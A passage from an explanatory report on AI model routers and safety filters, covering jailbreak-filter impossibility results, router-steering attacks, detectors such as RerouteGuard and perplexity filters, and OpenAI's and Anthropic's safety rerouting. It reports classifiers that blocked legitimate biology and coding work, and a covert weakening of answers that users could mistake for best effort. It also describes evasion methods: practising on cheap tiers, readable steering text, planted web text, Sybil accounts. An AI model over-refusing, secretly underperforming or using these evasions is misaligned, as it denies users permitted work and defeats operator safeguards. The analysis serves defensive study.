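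$$\Pr[F \text{ accepts a prompt from } G'] \approx \Pr[F \text{ accepts a prompt from } G]$$

A filter that accepts nearly all of the harmless prompts must then accept nearly all of the harmful ones too.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. These puzzles are quick to create but take a fixed, large amount of computation to solve. The proof also assumes that the filter's designers can try out prompts on the model, but that the filter can't use the model's internal workings when the filter runs.

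A second result covers filters on answers. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. Ball and colleagues prove similar limits for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, and for cases where the model cooperates with an attacker.

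These proofs are about what can exist, and they don't imply that Claude or GPT behaves like the models in them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main result may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them. Their example is a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that took more than $60 million. This is a fair reason not to rely completely on a filter, but it isn't an estimate of how often a real filter will fail.

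The theorem still allows a filter to stop most attacks and make the rest harder, which is what the red-teaming measured. A probe reads the model's activations, so the prompt theorem doesn't cover it. Nor does that theorem cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with such a filter might as well use it in place of the model, but this is less convincing for a service with several tiers. The operator may be able to afford a filter the size of the weak model on every tier. The theorem wouldn't apply to that filter on the weak tier, but it would on the strong one, where a harmful answer could do the most damage.

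### One filter, one weakness

A universal filter gives every tier the same protection, but a jailbreak that gets past it on one tier may get past it on all of them. Suppose a service has three tiers with separate filters, and each filter has an independent 10% chance of being broken in a given month. The chance that at least one is broken is 27.1%. If the tiers share one filter of the same quality, the chance is 10%, but breaking it exposes all three tiers. The average number of exposed tiers is 0.3 either way.

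Whether one shared filter or separate filters are safer depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a scam letter needs only one tier whose filter fails, and can probably reach that tier through a menu, a free account or a router they can steer. Separate filters give them three chances, so one filter is safer. Someone who needs the strong model's help with a cyberattack has to break the filter on that model's tier, so using different filters on the other tiers makes no direct difference.

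There may be an indirect difference, because a shared filter lets an attacker practise on the cheaper model. At the late-2026 prices given earlier, 198,000 typical requests would cost about $5,500 on GPT-6.2 Astra but only about $70 on GPT-6 Luna. If both models used the same filter, an attacker could search for a weakness on Luna and then try it on Astra. The jailbreak would still have to get past Astra's own refusals, and the operator might notice and close the account long before the 198,000th request. But separate filters would make practising on Luna much less useful.

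Adding a second check that works differently reduces this risk. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. Real filters, however, tend to make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between a probe and an ordinary classifier than between two ordinary classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But a probe is built for one model, so an operator couldn't use the most robust filter in their study unchanged on every tier. A shared text filter with a separate probe for each model would give every tier the same minimum protection and make a jailbreak that works on one model less likely to work on the others.

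### Is one filter easier to repair?

The main reply to the shared-failure argument is that an operator has only one filter to watch and fix. Attacks on any tier appear in the same records, and one update protects every model. Updates should be fairly quick with Anthropic's rules-based method, since Sharma and colleagues can change the written rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

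There is good evidence that developers can repair filters. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested successive versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the two agencies found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic responded by changing the system's design and improving particular filters. Anthropic also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires companies to look for such jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

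Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company repaired the model's safeguards after Amazon researchers bypassed them. Shortly after the model's launch on 9 June, the US government learned that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users.

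Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The repair took less than three weeks. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is another result on a fixed target. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, and on a universal filter those extra false alarms would affect users of every tier.

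The episode is weaker evidence of shared failure than it may appear. Mythos 5 went offline because the order named it, not because someone had broken a filter it shared with Fable 5. The bypass also seems to have been minor, since Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Still, the case shows that one reported weakness can interrupt a whole product line, and that an operator may need a plan for keeping some models available while it fixes a filter.

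None of these tests put one filter on several models behind a router, and each of Anthropic's filters guarded only one model at a time. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to comparing models when they compare a filter on Sonnet 3.7 with another on Opus 4, but they assume, based on the earlier study, that the filter matters much more than the model behind it. If that held across the tiers of a commercial service, a universal filter would remove most of the benefit of a downgrade. The assumption may hold less well for models whose refusals differ as much as GPT-4o's and Mixtral's.

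In a direct test, red-teamers would attack a service with a strong tier, a weak tier and a shared filter, and could choose or steer between the tiers. The researchers would record how long each jailbreak took to find, which tier it worked on first and whether it then worked on the other. Repeating the test with separate filters would show how much an attacker gains from practising on the weak tier.

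## Can a router go on reading requests and still be safe?

A router can keep reading requests fairly safely if the operator would accept an answer from any of the models it might choose, because an attacker then gains little by steering its choice. Detecting attempts to steer it is a less dependable defense. The best detector catches nearly all attacks of the kinds in its training data, but an attacker who knows how it works gets past it about three times in ten. To make their services safer, some developers also read requests and move risky ones to a different model, which a content-blind router can't do.

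### Comparing a request with ordinary ones

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard after measuring rerouting attacks. The detector sits in front of the router and blocks requests that seem to contain steering text. It pairs each new request with four ordinary requests from its training data. For each pair, a small language model turns both requests into embeddings, and a classifier estimates whether they are of the same kind (both ordinary or both altered) or of different kinds. RerouteGuard blocks the new request if at least three of the four pairs are classified as different.

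The researchers trained the detector on about 9,200 questions that all four RouteLLM routers rated as simple, with and without steering text in front. They generated 50 pieces of steering text with each of three attack methods and held back ten from each method for the final test. A version that skipped the comparison and judged each request by itself flagged more than 85% of ordinary MMLU and school maths questions as attacks, perhaps because they looked unlike the chat questions it was trained on.

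With the comparison, accuracy rounded to 100% in eleven of twelve tests and to 99% in the other. On the simple questions, the attacks' average success rate fell from over 90% to zero. The paper's introduction gives an average false-positive rate below 2.5%, while its conclusion gives one below 4%. Each test had equal numbers of ordinary and altered requests, so an accuracy that rounds to 100% means the detector blocked at most 1% of the ordinary ones. The check adds 0.009 seconds.

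The researchers then let the attackers adapt to the detector. Attackers who could see only the router's and detector's scores never succeeded. Those with full access to both systems' internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. Few outsiders have that much access, but everyone would have it if an operator installed a publicly available router and detector. If each new piece of steering text had an independent 29% chance of working, at least one of three would work 64% of the time.

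A more serious limitation for safety is that all these tests concern upgrades. The detector learned to recognise text that pushes simple questions to the strong model, and nobody has shown that it recognises text that pushes harmful requests to the weak one. It also doesn't check for harm, so it would miss the many harmful prompts in the earlier tests that would have gone to the weak model without any steering.

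It may be unclear what the detector should look for on a service like ChatGPT in 2025, where users could influence the router by describing the answer they wanted. Someone who asks for a short, fast answer could be using the router as intended or trying to reach a more compliant model, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

General-purpose guard models are no substitute. Meta's Prompt Guard and Llama Guard were right 44% to 58% of the time on these tests, where guessing would be right half the time. Their developers built them to find jailbreaks and unsafe subjects, not text that makes a harmless question look difficult. When the four routers voted on each request, attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time because the same text fooled most of the routers.

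### How unusual the text looks

A simpler detector measures perplexity, which is how unusual a text looks to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token *i* and the text has *n* tokens, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model assigned every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text would have a perplexity of 50. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary writing, and a small, old model such as GPT-2 can do the calculation with little compute.

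Shafran and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on school maths problems altered with one of their strings for the similarity router. A limit of 55 caught 97% of the altered problems and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. They then searched for strings with about the same perplexity as ordinary questions, and the same limit caught none of the problems altered with these. With the new strings, the average upgrade rate across all four routers and three sets of questions fell only from 94% to 81%.

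Changing the perplexity limit would not have fixed the filter. Given one altered maths problem and one ordinary one, the altered problem had the higher perplexity 66% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the router. For the other two sets of questions, the figure was 50% to 55%, close to chance.

Attackers can get past the filter without special effort by using readable steering text. Zhang and colleagues set their perplexity limit at about 224, the highest value among their ordinary requests, and the filter caught none of the text that GPT-4o had written. Adding that text to maths problems raised their average perplexity only from 39 to 44.

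An operator also has to decide what happens to a flagged request. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting it or sending it to the weak model. The second option works against someone who wants expensive answers for free. But if the weak model refuses less, an attacker looking for a downgrade would only need to make a harmful request look odd enough to be flagged. Rejecting the request avoids this.

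They also considered asking a large language model to judge whether each request looks natural, or to rewrite it before routing, but thought both were probably too expensive. At late-2026 prices, that objection is weaker for services with an expensive strong tier. Having GPT-6 Luna rewrite 1,000-token requests at the same length would cost $600 per million, or about 4% of the bill for a service that splits its traffic evenly between Astra and Luna.

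Shafran and colleagues also objected that rewriting can make answers worse. An operator could avoid that by sending only the rewritten request to the router and the original to the model. Rewriting would probably remove gibberish, but a plainly worded preference for a fast answer would survive.

### Limits on each user

An operator can also look for unusual users instead of unusual requests. Shafran and colleagues propose monitoring what share of each user's requests reaches the strong model. If the share is abnormally high, the router could raise that user's threshold to lower it. This doesn't depend on recognising any particular attack, so new kinds of steering text wouldn't get around it.

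Some people simply ask harder questions, and the router can't judge a user fairly until it has seen enough of their requests. An attacker can exploit that delay with a Sybil attack, which means opening many accounts to pose as many users. In the extreme case, each account sends a single request.

The limit therefore works better when accounts cost more. In the earlier arbitrage example, a user gained 1.8 cents from each Astra answer. If the router needs 20 requests before it can judge an account, each new account is worth 36 cents to the attacker. A phone check or a small deposit could easily cost more than that. Requiring only an email address for a free account probably wouldn't stop anyone who could automate sign-up.

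These limits do much less for safety. An attacker who wants one harmful answer may need to get only one request to the weak model, and a limit on each user's share of strong-model answers would not prevent that. The limit could even help the attacker, because a user who deliberately sends a run of difficult questions to the strong model would raise their own threshold, making their next request more likely to go to the weak one.

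Counting suspicious requests makes more sense for safety. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company does this for developers who use its most cyber-capable models. A developer can give each end user a unique identifier. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend that user after human review and warnings. If the developer hasn't supplied identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the developer's whole organisation. This gives developers a strong reason to track their users, although an attacker who opens a new account with the developer presumably gets a new identifier.

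### A safety floor

None of these measures is needed to protect refusals if every model the router can choose is safe enough. In a safety floor, the account, plan and other metadata determine which models a request may reach. The operator holds all of those models to one safety standard, and the router reads the text only to choose among them. If *A*(*m*) is the set of models permitted for metadata *m*, and *J*<sub>M</sub> is the share of test jailbreaks that model *M* answers harmfully, the rule is

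$$R(x, m) \in A(m), \quad \text{where } J_M \le J_{\max} \text{ for every } M \in A(m)$$

The operator chooses *J*<sub>max</sub>. The permitted set is content-blind, but the final choice isn't.

If the limit on harmful answers were 15%, GPT-4o (10.4%) and GPT-4-1106-preview (14%) would meet it in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but Mixtral (76%) wouldn't. An attacker who steered every prompt to GPT-4-1106-preview would raise the rate of harmful answers by 3.6 percentage points over GPT-4o alone. If the router could also use Mixtral, the attacker could raise it by 65.6 points.

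An operator who wanted to keep Mixtral could apply the standard to its answers after filtering, since a filter that missed 10% of the harmful ones would bring Mixtral within the limit. A universal safety filter can therefore help a model meet the standard. But the filter has to work as well on Mixtral's answers as it did in testing, and attackers will adapt to it.

Two models with the same average failure rate can still fail on different prompts. Suppose each gives harmful answers to 10% of jailbreak prompts and their failures are independent. An attacker who can try every prompt on both would succeed with 19% of them. With five such models, 41% would succeed. Models from one developer probably share many weaknesses, so the real increase would be smaller, but adding models to the permitted set never lowers the attacker's success rate. The operator would need to test the whole set against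 an attacker who can choose which model receives each prompt.

A single percentage is also too crude for subjects such as cyberattacks, where a model's capability matters as well as how often it refuses. The standard could set separate limits by subject, or allow the most capable models only for verified accounts. OpenAI already restricts its specialist cyber models this way. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, access depends on the approved organisation and project.

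Even with a floor, steering text can raise the operator's costs by moving a request from Luna to the more expensive Astra when both are permitted. Someone who can insert text into another person's request can still send that request to a worse model. The operator can reduce both risks with metadata, for example by leaving Astra out of the permitted set on cheap plans or capping each account's spending. The operator also has to repeat the safety tests whenever it adds or updates a model.

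### When ChatGPT switches models for safety

OpenAI has used the text of conversations to choose a model that it considers better for the user. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) said that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, would soon start moving to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it did this because its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

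By the end of that month, subscribers were complaining that ChatGPT was replacing the model they had chosen without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the system switched models message by message, that the change was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

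The Decoder pointed out that this description was broader than acute distress. Users also had to suspect a switch before they could find out about one. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they couldn't turn the feature off, and one complained that the model picker was "now basically UI theater".

Many users thought the system reacted to harmless messages. The Decoder later described complaints that it switched models after people vented about work or role-played fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. By then, some answers carried a label showing that another model had retried the request. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. In one pair, the user asked twice for ChatGPT to condense a reply. The model the user had selected handled the plain request, while a safety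 model handled the one that included praise and a pet name for the chatbot.

This is suggestive, but it comes from one pseudonymous user, and a language model sorted the data. The two requests may also have followed different conversations. The complaints show that the system affected people who didn't think they needed help, but not how often it was wrong, because people whose conversations were switched for good reason are unlikely to post about it.

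OpenAI also improved ChatGPT's default model, which users would have reached without a switch. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain it. By OpenAI's own measure, answers that fell short of the behaviour it wanted became 65% to 80% less common. Retraining the default model is closer to a safety floor, because a person in distress depends less on a classifier noticing their distress.

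But OpenAI still reads conversations for signs of risk. In 2026, it introduced short "safety summaries", which carry relevant facts from earlier conversations into later ones for a limited time. With that context, ChatGPT can respond more carefully to a message that looks harmless by itself. As of September 2026, ChatGPT could still switch models for safety.

### Cyber requests at OpenAI

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model that could give less help with an attack. Users who did legitimate security work could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

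OpenAI launched the rerouting before the notices telling users about it were ready. In the company's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that "your choice is not really your choice", and the complaint appeared alongside a quoted statement that notices were coming. OpenAI then added them, starting with a test version of its command-line tool.

The classifiers made mistakes, as OpenAI had said they would. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide, refers to dozens of reports from people whose ordinary programming work had triggered the classifiers. It also explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, including those unrelated to security. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. That would be fairer to someone with one wrongly flagged request, but it would also make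 it easier for an attacker to keep trying different wordings.

Under OpenAI's rules for developers with access to GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, suspicious traffic can instead lead to an error message or a temporary loss of access. The rules don't mention sending it to another model. The text of a request can therefore still affect whether the developer gets an answer, but not which model gives it. These rules apply to the API, and OpenAI says Codex has different ones.

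Disputes about hidden switching continued in 2026. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user argued that OpenAI must have swapped the model because Codex gave worse results through a subscription than through the API. Different settings could also explain the gap. A reply on behalf of the team said that account activity might limit access to some models, but declined to explain the checks. When a router uses account activity, its choices can be harder to steer with a single message, but they can be just as hard for users to understand or challenge.

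### Fallback on Claude

Anthropic calls it a fallback when a classifier stops one Claude model from answering and a less capable one answers instead. The table combines the rules from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Subject of the flagged request | On Fable 5 and 5.1 | On Opus 5.5 |
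|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| A few tasks in building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model may answer | No model answers |

In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and the user decides what to do. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up fallback.

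Fallback sends a request to a second model only when a safety classifier blocks it, according to the documentation for UK AISI's evaluation tool. If the model itself refuses, the request isn't sent to another model. Fallback is therefore narrower than passing on refused requests, which seemed dangerous earlier because the second model may answer them. The fallback model is also less capable in the subject that caused the block, and it has its own safeguards.

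The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text that the user didn't write can cause a fallback. Someone could presumably plant such text on a web page to make other people's sessions drop to an older model. Content-blind routing would prevent this. Users do see a notice when a fallback happens and can switch back, but the same text may trigger the classifier again.

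Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when the model has written nothing. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it charges only in the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes. An attacker who sends thousands of variations then has to pay for the failed attempts, but a harmless user also has to pay when a classifier blocks a request by mistake.

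Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was deliberate, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. It said the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how much it missed. Professional biologists still couldn't use the model for much of their work.

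### Weakening an answer without saying so

Fable 5's launch also included a safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic limited how useful the answers would be. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics found the policy in the model's 319-page system card within hours of the launch. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic.

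This policy raised the same complaint about disclosure as rerouting, even though no other model was involved, because users could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best effort. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back.

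Anthropic apologised the next day and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a longer explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), it said it had hidden the safeguard because attackers can probe one they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Anthropic concluded that hiding it had been "the wrong tradeoff".

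The argument for secrecy has some force, since an attacker can use a visible switch to check whether a change of wording worked. But when the safeguard is hidden, users who don't know that an answer has been weakened can't report a false positive, rephrase the question or try another model. Fortune (2026) noted that the critics wanted more than visibility. Anthropic kept the restriction and later applied similar classifiers to Opus 5.5.

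Even visible switches can mislead people who test models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each fallback in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. An evaluator who didn't check the log could credit Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 did.

### A lever for attackers and a tool for defenders

Content-blind routing stops an attacker from steering the choice of model, but it also prevents the operator from sending a risky request to a model that would handle it better. The operator loses less if it would have blocked the request anyway, because a filter can still read and block requests when the router is blind.

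Suppose a strong model complies with 10% of harmful cyber requests, and its help does 10 units of harm. A less capable model complies with 20%, but its help does only 1 unit. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and occasionally flags a harmless one.

| What happens to a flagged request | Average harm per harmful request | What a wrongly flagged user gets |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model answers anyway | 1.00 | The strong model's answer |
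| The less capable model answers | 0.28 | A less capable answer |
| The filter blocks it | 0.10 | No answer |

Blocking prevents the most harm, but safety routing is much less disruptive for a harmless user flagged by mistake, so the operator can flag more requests. A blind router with a filter can offer the first and last rows of the table but not the middle one. For cybersecurity, checking who the user is can make up for some of that loss. No similar substitute exists for users in distress, because safety routing switches models to give them a better answer and a refusal could be the worst response.

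Attackers can try to avoid safety routing by disguising a request. If they succeed, they get the strong model, as they would under a blind router that assigned it to them. But the comparison holds only if the operator would have offered the strong model even without safety routing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because it had classifiers to redirect dangerous requests, so anyone who evades them reaches a model that Anthropic might otherwise have held back.

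Attackers can also trigger the switch on purpose. They gain little if the operator lets a request's text move it only to a model that is at least as safe for that request. This rule is harder to follow than it looks, because a model that handles cyberattack requests more safely may be easier to persuade to write a scam letter, and on Claude the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation. The extra risk on Claude is probably small, since users can generally choose the older Opus models themselves. On a service where users can't otherwise choose the fallback model, the operator could limit the switch to a single message, as Turley said ChatGPT did.

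Safety routing also creates a privacy risk that content-blind routing avoids. Chen found that ordinary routing decisions reveal a little about what people ask. A log entry showing that a special safety model answered would reveal much more, because it records that a classifier flagged the user as possibly in distress. An operator that uses such a model could leave its name out of long-term logs and still tell the user at the time which model answered.
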